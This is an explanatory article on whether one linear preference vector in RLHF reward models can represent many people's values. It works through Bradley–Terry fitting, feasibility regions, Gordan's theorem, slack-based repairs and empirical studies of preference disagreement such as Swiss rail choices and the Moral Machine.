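# Can One Linear Preference Vector Represent Many People's Values?

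## What is a preference vector, and why assume that everyone shares one?

A preference vector is a list of numbers that records how much a person cares about each of several qualities when choosing between options. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, the options are usually a language model's possible responses to a request, and the qualities are things like length, politeness or caution. Developers record which responses people choose, summarize those choices as a preference vector, and train the model to produce responses that score well. In much of the theory behind this practice, researchers assume that everyone's choices reflect the same preference vector. But people often disagree about which response is better, so it is unclear what, if anything, a single vector can represent.

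### Features, weights and scores

A feature vector describes a response with one number for each feature. A person's preference vector contains a weight for each of those features, which is positive if the person wants more of the feature, negative if they want less, and zero if they don't care. The response's score for that person is the sum of each weight times the matching feature. This sum is called a dot product, and a reward of this form is a linear reward.

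Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Cal, use an assistant and judge its responses on two features, detail and caution. Ana wants detail and is indifferent to caution, so her vector is (1, 0). Ben cares only about caution, so his is (0, 1). Cal, whose vector is (−0.8, 0.6), likes caution and dislikes detail. All three ask whether they may combine two common painkillers. Response A describes both drugs thoroughly but gives no warnings, B briefly tells them to ask a pharmacist, and C explains a fair amount and includes most of the warnings.

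| | A = (1, 0) | B = (0, 1) | C = (0.5, 0.8) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A, C, B |
| Ben (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | B, C, A |
| Cal (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.08 | B, C, A |

For example, Cal's score for C is −0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.08. Ben and Cal rank the three responses in the same order, and Ana ranks them in the reverse order. Three responses are too few to distinguish Ben from Cal, but a choice between (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.2) would distinguish them, because Ben would choose the first and Cal the second.

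Geometrically, a linear reward orders candidate responses by projecting them onto a single direction, as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes. If we draw the preference vector as an arrow and project each response at a right angle onto the arrow's line, the order of the projections along the line gives the ranking. The arrow's length does not affect the ranking.

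A choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their feature vectors. A minus B is (1, −1), and its dot product with Cal's vector is −1.4, so Cal picks B. We can also use a person's choices to narrow down their vector. Someone who picks A over B must put more weight on detail than on caution, which rules out half of all possible vectors. The vectors that are consistent with every observed choice make up a set called the feasibility region.

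### How comparisons become a reward

Few people could write down their own weights, so developers infer them from choices. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. The reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to any response, including responses no person has ever judged. In the last step the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm maximises

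average reward − β × (distance from the original model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and β sets how much that movement costs. Without some such restraint the language model tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Annotators take part only in the second step, and however much they disagree there, the language model receives one number per response. Some of what they report is lost even before training. Certain interfaces let annotators grade the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, but developers typically keep only which response the annotator preferred.

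RLHF is a smaller share of post-training than it was in 2023. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Lambert says preference training still governs style and the subtle wishes that are hard to quantify, which is where people probably differ most.

To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the chance that a person picks A is

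P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability of a choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each option a 50% chance, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Ana, who scores A 1 point above B, would pick A about 73% of the time, and Cal, who scores B 1.4 points above A, would pick B about 80% of the time. Training then fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) summed over all comparisons. At a gap of 1, a choice that agrees with the rewards adds 0.31 to this total and a choice that contradicts them adds 1.31.

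When only Ana is choosing, the natural explanation for the 27% is that she was tired, misread something, or found the two responses close. Developers who pool many people's choices apply the same explanation to everybody. In the pooled data, Ben's steady preference for B looks just like a slip by Ana. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write that RLHF methods assume there is one true reward function, which human preferences reflect with some noise. They argue that when the data come from people with different values, fitting that function becomes an opaque way of aggregating preferences.

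### Why a weighted sum

The Bradley–Terry formula does not require a linear reward. That assumption comes partly from how engineers build reward models. In the widely used design that *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes, a language model reads the prompt and the response, and one linear layer converts its internal state at the final token, a long list of numbers, into a single reward. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats that list as the feature vector and the layer's weights as the preference vector. These vectors have 2,048 entries for the small model Gemma 2B and 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the entries have no labels such as "detail" or "caution".

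Theorists go further and hold the features fixed. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume a "known and fixed" feature function, obtained by removing the last layer of a pre-trained model. They acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT inherited, could keep adjusting its features while it learned the reward, and that they freeze the features for simplicity. A theorem about linear rewards therefore describes the last layer exactly, but it describes the rest of training only to the extent that the features stay fixed. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) still works mostly with linear rewards, both for the people and for the output.

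Assuming that rewards are linear is less restrictive than it seems. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward has to be linear in the chosen features but can be arbitrarily nonlinear in the raw attributes of a response. For example, a linear reward can represent a user who wants some detail but not too much if "detail squared" is added as a feature with a negative weight. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) appeals instead to the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the idea that language models encode concepts as directions in their internal space. If that is right, their features may already be rich enough for a weighted sum to capture what a user likes, though the hypothesis could fail for some tastes.

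In tests on reward models that handle images as well as text, *BaseReward* (2025) found that a single linear layer on top gave the worst results and two layers with a nonlinear step between them gave the best. This seems to be evidence against a linear preference vector, but the second layer is itself a weighted sum. If we count the first layer as part of the features, the second still acts as a preference vector.

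### One vector for everyone

A linear model can use one preference vector for everyone or a different one for each person. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) give each user their own weights on a shared set of features, and the mathematics still works. They observe that the usual practice amounts to assuming a single user whose preferences are the average of the population's.

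There are respectable reasons to assume one shared vector. A company that ships one model to everyone wants one training target. The datasets usually lack annotator identities, and a person may contribute only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate their own vector. Barreto and colleagues show that where users agree, a reward model that doesn't depend on the user can need fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. And if disagreement is mostly error, pooling everyone's comparisons is right because the errors average out.

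Disagreement between annotators does not seem to be mostly error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, from signal, which comes from annotators' own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can remove noise, but they can't remove signal without removing the beliefs behind it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined which kind is more common in two datasets where several people had judged each pair of responses. Among pairs on which at least one person felt strongly, people disagreed about the better response in 39% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Differences over how long the answer should be, similar to Ana and Cal's disagreement about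 length and detail, played a part in 38% and 44% of them, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. The sorting is rough, because the researchers who did it agreed only moderately with one another, but the figures would have to be far off for careless annotators to explain most of the disagreement.

The worry dates from the first wave of RLHF chatbots. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed the method in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, when GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2 were the current models. Under the heading "A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans", they classed this as a fundamental problem, meaning one that developers cannot fully solve without moving away from RLHF. Their evidence was thin by later standards. They cited agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three early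 projects, some of them between annotators and researchers, and one study that found distinct clusters of feedback. They added that techniques of the time modelled differences between evaluators as noise, so that "the majority wins". This was too simple, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They proved that standard reward training can depart from the majority's ranking even when some preference vector would reproduce it.

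Even a model that reliably follows the majority can disappoint many users. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the first answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its support disappoints every user about half the time.

### Three meanings of "represent"

Whether one linear preference vector can represent many people's values depends on what "represent" means. It could mean that the vector predicts each person's choices, matches majority preferences, or maximises some stated measure of how well off people are collectively.

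A single vector can't predict everyone's choices. Ana picks A over B, so a vector that predicts her must put more weight on detail than on caution. Ben picks B over A, which requires the opposite, so no vector can predict both of them. Across the three responses, a single vector can predict at most six of the nine pairwise choices, and any vector that reaches six gets all of Ben's and Cal's right and none of Ana's. Predicting probabilities instead doesn't help, because one vector gives everyone the same chance of choosing A over B, while the true chances are 73% for Ana, 27% for Ben and 20% for Cal. More data wouldn't help either, because we already know each person's preferences exactly. The same problem arises for any two people who firmly disagree about a pair, so the open questions concern the other two meanings.

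Two of the three users prefer B to C, C to A, and B to A, and Ben's vector produces that ranking, so one vector can agree with the majorities in this case. For other groups, the majority ranking may be one that no preference vector produces. Ge and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, therefore require a rule to return the majority ranking only if it is realizable, meaning that some preference vector produces it. Ana loses all three votes, and the majority standard does not measure how much she loses.

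Collective welfare depends on how high each person scores a response, not just on how they rank it. The most familiar measure is the total score. Because the scores are linear, as Wojtowicz and colleagues note, adding up people's vectors gives a vector whose scores are the sums of their scores. For Ana, Ben and Cal the sum is (0.2, 1.6), which gives A 0.2, B 1.6 and C 1.38, so B wins again. The result depends on the scale of each vector, which cannot be determined from rankings. If Ana's vector is multiplied by ten, she still ranks the responses A, C, B, but the sum becomes (9.2, 1.6) and A wins. All three vectors in the example have length one, a convention that Ge and colleagues also adopt in the 2026 paper, and which treats nobody's preferences as more intense than anyone else's. The result also depends on the measure. A developer who looks at the lowest score instead of the total would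 pick C, which leaves nobody below 0.08, whereas B leaves Ana at 0 and A leaves Cal at −0.8. The vector (1, 1) also ranks C first, although none of the three users does.

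## What happens to the feasibility model when users disagree?

In the feasibility model, every recorded choice is a constraint on one unknown preference vector v. If a person picks one response over another, and d is the chosen response's feature vector minus the rejected one's, then v must satisfy v · d > 0. Learning means finding the vectors that satisfy all these constraints. This works well for one person who answers consistently. When developers pool the choices of people who disagree, there may be no such vector, or there may be one that misrepresents most of those people.

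### One person's choices leave a cone

Each choice rules out a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin at right angles to d. The vectors that fit every choice form a cone, because if a vector fits the choices, so does any positive multiple of it. With two features, we can picture the cone as an arc of directions on a circle. Ana's vector lies at 0°, Ben's at 90° and Cal's at about 143°, measured anticlockwise from pure detail.

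Suppose we know only Cal's choices. Cal picks B over A, so Cal's vector must point between 45° and 225°. Cal also picks (0, 0.2) over (1, 0.5), which raises the lower limit to 107°, and C over A, which brings the upper limit down to 212°. The other choices already imply Cal's choice of B over C. The remaining arc contains Cal's vector, but also the vectors of people who mostly want caution and barely mind detail, and of people who dislike both.

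With more features we need a computer, and the standard tool is a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Here it finds the largest margin t such that v · d ≥ t for every recorded choice, with each weight kept between −1 and 1. If this t is positive, the v that achieves it is in the feasibility region. If it is zero, no vector satisfies every choice.

Market researchers have used this approach, which they call the "polyhedral method", since the early 2000s to learn what customers want from a product. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) presents a version that provably shrinks the region at a steady rate. The paper assumes that the person has a unique true utility function and that nobody makes an error in giving or recording the answers. According to a footnote, the "decision maker" in this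 literature can stand for many customers, provided their preferences are identical.

### The Cutting Plane Preference Learner

Simeone, in *A Theory-Driven Approach to Large Language Models Alignment with Human Feedback*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, applies the method to chatbots. A user asks a question, the model writes two answers, and software scores each answer on properties such as length or clarity. The user sees only the answers and picks one. Simeone makes five assumptions:

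- The user's score for an answer is linear in the features.
- The preference vector has length one.
- No two answers ever tie.
- The user always picks the higher-scoring answer.
- The features are statistically independent of one another, which is hard to believe of, say, length and level of detail.

The algorithm, called the Cutting Plane Preference Learner, collects the user's choices and computes the feasibility region. It then averages the vectors in the region, coordinate by coordinate, and rescales the average to length one. Simeone chose this middle vector because it limits the error if the true vector lies at the region's edge. For the four choices above, it is at 159°, or (−0.94, 0.35), about 16° from Cal's real vector. When a new pair of answers arrives, the algorithm takes the dot product of their difference with this estimate and gives the user the higher-scoring answer instead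 of offering a choice.

Simeone also works out how many comparisons this takes with two features. If the differences are normally distributed around zero with the same spread in both features, their directions are uniform on the circle. To confine v to an arc of θ radians, it is enough that one boundary falls within θ/2 of v on each side. A random boundary misses a given window of width θ/2 with probability 1 − θ/4π, so k boundaries all miss it with probability (1 − θ/4π)^k. The chance that at least one of the two windows stays empty is at most twice that. If we want this chance to be no more than δ, it suffices that

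k ≥ (4π/θ) ln(2/δ).

For θ = 0.1, which is about 6°, and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 464 comparisons. This is a cautious estimate because every boundary crosses the circle at two opposite points, and Simeone counts only one. Counting both would halve the number to 232.

Simeone's extensions to other cases are weaker. For n features, Simeone splits the features into pairs, treats each pair as a separate circle, and obtains a bound that grows roughly with the square root of n. But a comparison constrains only the total score, and may leave any particular pair of weights unconstrained. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed accuracy, the number of questions needed grows at least in proportion to the number of features, even if the questions are chosen as well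 as possible. The square-root bound therefore cannot hold when there are enough features. Simeone's formula for features with whole-number scores contains error terms that shrink only when the scale has very many levels. On the scale from 0 to 3 used in some of the thesis's simulations, these terms are too large for the formula to apply.

To test the algorithm, Simeone took pairs of AI-written answers from a public dataset of 5,240 observations and fixed eight preference vectors, evenly spaced around the circle. The algorithm learned each vector from one part of the data and predicted choices on the rest. Its accuracy was 1 for all eight. The baseline, a majority vote of 31 language models, scored between 0.25 and 0.75.

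We can learn little about people from these results, because Simeone computed the "choices" from the preset vectors, so the labels had to fit the model's assumptions. The test shows that the algorithm can recover the effects of a vector when one exists. The baseline is also odd, because the 31 models voted by their own standards and had no information about the preset vector. Their score mostly measures whether that vector happened to match those standards. They scored 0.25 on one vector and 0.69 on its near-opposite. The distance between the preset and recovered vectors reached 0.38, or about 22°, even though every prediction was right. No pair in the test data had a boundary between the two vectors, so the data could not reveal the error.

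### Choosing the questions, and asking real people

A system that chooses its questions needs far fewer than one that asks them at random. Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to compare possible outcomes of the US system for allocating donor hearts, described by six measures such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. Their algorithm starts with questions whose boundary cuts through the centre of the remaining region, so either answer removes a large part of it. The algorithm needed about 40 questions per person. In their simulations, random questions had not reached the target accuracy after 250.

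Each volunteer then answered ten random questions as a check. The volunteer's own fitted vector predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly. This rose to 91.2% when the researchers accepted any answer that the vector contradicted by no more than 0.1, so most of the misses were near-ties. Thirteen volunteers had also explained their reasoning, and the researchers gave these volunteers' earlier answers and explanations to language models. The best language model predicted 79.2% of this group's answers, compared with 82.3% for the linear vectors. A linear vector therefore seems a reasonable model of one person in this setting. But its accuracy is well below the perfect accuracy in Simeone's test, and a strict feasibility model cannot accommodate even one answer that doesn't fit.

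*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) separates predicting a person's choices from recovering their weights. If the person's answers contain no errors, prediction is easy. The number of random comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of features, and in inverse proportion to the rate of wrong predictions we will tolerate. Recovering the weights can still be impossible. Suppose a person likes every feature, and one response in each comparison is better than the other on all of them. The person always picks the better response, whatever their weights are, so we can predict every choice but learn nothing about how much weight they give each feature.

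Errors make prediction harder when people err more often on close calls, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. If the data consist of near-ties, each answer is almost a coin flip, and Ge and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as the tolerated error rate falls. This doesn't happen if the comparisons are well spread. But errors can make the weights easier to recover. If a person's errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, we can infer how much more they like A than B from how often they pick A, whereas error-free choices would show only that they prefer A. This is why Zhu, Jordan and Jiao could prove that the weights are learnable under that formula, as long as the comparisons vary in every direction.

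A researcher who can choose the questions can recover the weights even when the answers contain errors. Ge and colleagues do this by asking the same question many times and trusting the majority answer. This works only if the same person answers every time. If a different user answers each time, the majority answer is the group's majority view, which the method wrongly treats as one person's true preference.

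### Three honest choices that no vector satisfies

Now let Ana, Ben and Cal contribute one choice each to the same dataset:

- Ana picks A over B. The difference is (1, −1), so the weight on detail must exceed the weight on caution.
- Cal picks (0, 1) over (1, 0.5). The difference is (−1, 0.5), so the weight on caution must exceed twice the weight on detail.
- Ben picks (0.5, 0.8) over (0.5, 0.3). The difference is (0, 0.5), so the weight on caution must be positive.

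Any two of these choices are compatible. The vector (2, 1) satisfies Ana's and Ben's, and Ben's own vector satisfies Ben's and Cal's. Even Ana's and Cal's fit together, with (−1, −1.5) for example, although that describes a person who dislikes both detail and caution, which is true of neither of them. But the three differences add up to zero:

(1, −1) + (−1, 0.5) + (0, 0.5) = (0, 0).

A vector that satisfied all three choices would have a positive dot product with each difference. But the three dot products must sum to zero, which is impossible if all three are positive, so the feasibility region is empty. This happens even though nobody made a mistake and no two people judged the same pair.

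A nineteenth-century theorem by the German mathematician Paul Gordan turns this into a general test. In the form that *The dual of the space of interactions in neural network models* (2015) proves, exactly one of two things is true of any list of differences d₁, …, dₖ:

1. Some vector v satisfies v · dᵢ > 0 for every i.
2. Some weights yᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, satisfy y₁d₁ + … + yₖdₖ = 0.

Both cannot hold, for the reason we saw with Ana, Ben and Cal, whose weights are all 1. A picture makes it easier to see why at least one must hold. *A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (2011) explains that if we plot the differences as points, either they all lie strictly on one side of some boundary through the origin, or their convex hull contains the origin. (With two features, the hull is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around the points.) If the hull does not contain the origin,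 we can use its point nearest the origin as v.

The theorem covers some familiar contradictions. When Ana picks A over B and Ben picks B over A, their differences are opposite and sum to zero. When one person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the differences around the cycle also sum to zero. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking an annotator's stability by looking for such cycles instead of asking the same question twice. This check is useful, but a feasibility region can be empty without any cycle. Ana, Ben and Cal's three choices compare three separate pairs of places, so a search for reversed pairs or cycles would find nothing wrong.

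How easily choices expose disagreement depends heavily on the number of features, n. Any contradictory set of choices contains a contradictory subset of at most n + 1 choices. With two features, three choices can be enough to expose a disagreement. With the 2,048 features of a reward model built on Gemma 2B, a contradiction may involve as many as 2,049 choices, with every smaller selection of them consistent. And if the differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some vector satisfies them all no matter how people answered. A developer could collect 2,048 such comparisons, decide every answer by coin flip, and still find a vector that fits. A non-empty region is therefore very weak evidence that people agree.

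### A region that leaves people out

With different comparisons, the same three people produce a non-empty region. Suppose Ana's choice gives the difference (1, 1), Ben's gives (0, 1) and Cal's gives (−0.2, 1). Each choice agrees with that person's own vector, with scores of 1, 1 and 0.76. The vectors that satisfy all three lie between 11° and 135°.

The feasible region contains Ben's vector, at 90°, but not Ana's, at 0°, or Cal's, at 143°. Ben's choice requires a positive weight on caution, which rules out Ana's vector because its weight on caution is zero. Ana's choice requires the two weights to have a positive sum, which rules out Cal's vector because its weights sum to −0.2.

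The Cutting Plane Preference Learner would return the middle of this arc, 73°, which is the vector (0.29, 0.96). This vector reproduces all three recorded choices. But it puts B above A, which is wrong for Ana, and (1, 0.5) above (0, 0.2), which is wrong for Cal. Simeone's guarantee doesn't help, because it only ensures that the estimate is close to the true vector, and pooled data has no true vector. An empty region would at least alert the developer to a problem. Here the linear program finds a solution and the training accuracy is perfect, so the developer has no reason to look further until a new choice empties the region.

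This seems to be the more dangerous of the two failures. It is also likely to be common when there are many features and few comparisons, because almost any pooled dataset then has a solution.

### Error or disagreement?

An empty region proves that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. If Ana had made all three contradictory choices herself, the differences would be the same and would still sum to zero, and we would probably conclude that she had made a mistake. The constraints don't record who made each choice or why.

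Other possible explanations are that a person's score is not linear in the chosen features or that their preferences change. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed people about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Four participants changed their minds while reasoning about whether a feature was relevant. Two of them reconsidered whether it mattered that a patient had dependents after the interviewer asked for their reasons. Such a person's answers may not fit any fixed vector, but it would be strange to call either the earlier or the later answers errors.

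Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair on which anonymous annotators split evenly. Everyone may be answering at random, there may be two firm camps, or everyone may be indifferent and choosing only because an answer is required. All three populations produce identical data, so collecting more of the same kind would not help tell them apart. Yet a developer should respond to them differently, by averaging out the errors in the first case, building separate models in the second, and allowing people to abstain in the third.

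### What slack does to a disagreement

Researchers who expect inconsistent answers usually loosen the constraints. They replace v · d > 0 with v · d ≥ −s, where the slack s is the amount by which the vector may contradict that answer. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) developed such a method in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* to help a Los Angeles agency choose a policy for allocating housing to homeless people. They give each answer its own slack and cap the total at an error budget, Γ. A budget of zero brings back the strict model. They suggest setting Γ by assuming a typical size for a person's random errors and increasing Γ with the square root of the number of questions. If the answers are more inconsistent than the budget allows, there is still no vector that satisfies all the constraints.

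An earlier method by Bertsimas and O'Hair instead caps the number of wrong answers, regardless of how wrong each one is. Vayanos and colleagues consider that too permissive, since a person is likely to err only when they slightly prefer one option. This is a good argument for one person, but it fails for a population because we should expect large contradictions between people with different values. Ana scores A a full point above B, while Cal scores B 1.4 points above A. An error budget that suits one annotator's slips will be far too small for the two of them, and a budget large enough for both will treat one person's firm preference as a big mistake.

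We can see what slack does by applying it to Ana, Ben and Cal's contradictory choices. The vector must keep length one, since otherwise shrinking it to zero would satisfy every loosened constraint. Kadziński, Badura and Figueira (2019), in *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding*, describe two common ways to fit a model to inconsistent judgments, which are to minimise the sum of the errors and to minimise the largest error. They also discuss searching for the largest set of judgments that are consistent with each other. Here is what each of these gives:

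| Rule | Vector | Whose choice it overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total slack | (0.71, 0.71) | Cal's, by 0.35 |
| Smallest total slack (tied) | (−0.71, −0.71) | Ben's, by 0.35 |
| Smallest maximum slack | (0.6, 0.8) | Ana's and Cal's, by 0.2 each |
| Largest consistent set | Any that satisfies two choices | Ana's, Ben's or Cal's |

Minimising the total slack produces a tie between two opposite vectors, one giving both features equal positive weights and the other giving both equal negative weights. Minimising the largest slack gives a single vector that violates two people's preferences slightly. Keeping the largest consistent set lets us discard any one of the three preferences, and the remaining pairs lead to quite different vectors. Each rule therefore determines whose preference counts, although it was designed to correct one person's mistakes.

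Kadziński and colleagues prefer to find the source of the contradiction. Their method combines the inequalities step by step and records where each new one came from. Ana's choice requires the weight on detail to exceed the weight on caution, and Cal's requires the weight on caution to exceed twice the weight on detail. Combining these eliminates detail and requires the weight on caution to be negative, which contradicts Ben's choice. Tracing the record back leads to the three original choices. They form an irreducible infeasible set, meaning that removing any one of them removes the contradiction.

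The next step in the procedure is to show the conflicting judgments to the decision maker, who can then revise them. This is sensible with one person, but if we showed these three choices to Ana, Ben and Cal, each would find nothing wrong with their own choice and decline to change it.

### What changes when each choice carries a user label

If the developer knows who made each choice, even under a pseudonym, the obvious step is to compute a separate region for each user. If every user's region is non-empty but the pooled region is empty, differences between users are enough to explain the contradiction without any user having made an error. If one user's own region is empty, the problem is in that user's answers or in the linear model of them.

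This test needs a lot of data per person. In the example, Ana, Ben and Cal have made one choice each, so each of their regions is half the plane and cannot be empty. A user's choices can never contradict each other if their differences are linearly independent, and with thousands of features, hardly any annotator will make enough choices for the differences to become dependent. Even a non-empty region does not show that a user made no errors, because one wrong answer can exclude the user's true vector while leaving other vectors in the region.

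Asking the same question more than once avoids the problem, because someone who answers it both ways has contradicted themselves, however many features there are. Saravanan and colleagues show how to use repeated questions to measure the part of the disagreement that persists. They subtract the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer about a pair from the rate at which two different people disagree about it. The difference equals half the variance, across people, of their average answer, with one option counted as +1 and the other as −1.

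If Ana, Ben and Cal answer with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, they pick A over B 73%, 27% and 20% of the time. Two answers from independently drawn users differ 48% of the time, and two answers from the same user differ 37% of the time. The 11-percentage-point gap measures the lasting disagreement between users. If all three had the same underlying preference and erred only at random, the gap would be zero. If they never erred, the two rates would be 44% and 0%.

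The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws from an unchanged preference. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more consistent than they are, and someone who has changed their mind will look erratic. The researchers tested their formulas only on synthetic data, where neither can happen. Studies of human judgment try to separate these effects by varying the time between repetitions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), groups of 30 and 82 people chose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some choices recurred in every session. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) extended the design to 1,410 participants and presented six scenarios twice in every session. A person who reverses an answer within the hour probably slipped or was close to indifferent, while one who gives the same answer twice on Monday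 and the opposite answer twice on Friday may have changed their mind.

Labels that identify users can mislead when people contribute unequally. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) examines a corpus in which one annotator left most items unlabelled. A substantial part of the apparent disagreement was associated with those missing annotations. Restricting the analysis to items that this annotator did label changes the agreement figures but does not correct them, because those items may be unusual. The problem could be noticed only because the data identified the annotators.

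Using the user labels can take more data, as Barreto and colleagues' earlier result on users who agree implies. But a reward model that can distinguish between users can also make the same predictions for all of them, so the best such model predicts at least as well as the best model that can't tell them apart. When users disagree, it can predict much better.

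## How far apart are people's preference vectors when they are measured?

Distinguishing between users improves predictions only if their preference vectors differ. Researchers have measured such differences by fitting weights to the choices of individuals or groups, on subjects ranging from train journeys to heart transplants. The fitted vectors differ, but some of the apparent distance between them comes from how the researchers defined the features or from errors in the fit.

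### Train travellers in Switzerland

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, reanalysed a survey in which 388 Swiss train travellers each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). Neural networks turned these attributes into features for time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The researchers then fitted weights on these three features, requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one.

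With one set of weights for everybody, the model reproduced 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average, or a little over seven of the nine. Splitting the travellers into two groups with their own weights raised this to 81.5%, and three groups raised it to 84.5%. These are the three groups, averaged over ten runs:

| Group | Travellers | Time | Cost | Comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
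| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups seem to reflect real differences. The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, yet business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were almost twice as common in the cost group. The groups' weights are also far apart. Even the two most similar sets of weights imply opposite choices on about 43% of the survey's comparisons, although the training procedure exaggerates this by rewarding differences between groups.

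Surprisingly, three such different vectors improved the fit by only four percentage points, or about a third of a choice per person. Even this gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers measured the fit on the same nine choices that the algorithm used to assign each traveller to the best-fitting group.

Most of the choices that the single set of weights got wrong may have little to do with disagreement. When the features no longer had to match their definitions of time, cost and comfort, a single reward for all travellers reproduced 96.4% of the choices. Some of this could be memorisation, because networks of that size have about 2,700 adjustable numbers for only 3,492 choices, and no two travellers judged the same pair of routes, so they never contradicted each other directly. But a version that enforced the definitions only weakly still reproduced 89.5% of choices with one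 set of weights, and 86.4% with three. A model with three groups could always give them all the same weights, so this drop must come from the training. In this dataset, the definition of the features affected the fit more than the number of vectors did.

The labels also warrant some caution, because the researchers only partly defined comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In 28% of comparisons, each route was better on one of these, and the model could score either one as more comfortable. The single shared vector put 99% of its weight on comfort, probably because the comfort scores in these cases could be fitted to people's choices.

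### From 1.3 million voters to one vector

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail and every option kills someone. One of the site's creators said its original purpose was only to describe people's preferences, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used the data to build a system that chooses what the car should do.

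They had about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million voters. Each option had 23 features, which recorded whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were in total, and how many belonged to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The researchers fitted a vector to each voter, using a model much like Bradley–Terry but with a normal curve:

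P(x over y) = Φ(v · (x − y)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. They then averaged the 1.3 million vectors, and the car would choose the option with the highest score under the average. They averaged in advance because a car with failed brakes has no time to consult a million separate models.

The researchers did not rescale the vectors to length one before averaging them. In this model a longer vector means more predictable choices, so people who answered more consistently had more influence on the average. But consistency doesn't measure how much is at stake. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves make a similar point about a kidney exchange study in which Freedman and colleagues fitted shared weights to the choices of 289 online workers. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that helping the young patient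 is nine times as valuable.

Noothigattu and colleagues compared the average vector with a simulated election. They sampled voters, generated rankings from the voters' fitted vectors, and found the winner by Borda count, which scores an option by how often voters prefer it to the others. With two options, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the average vector produced the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten.

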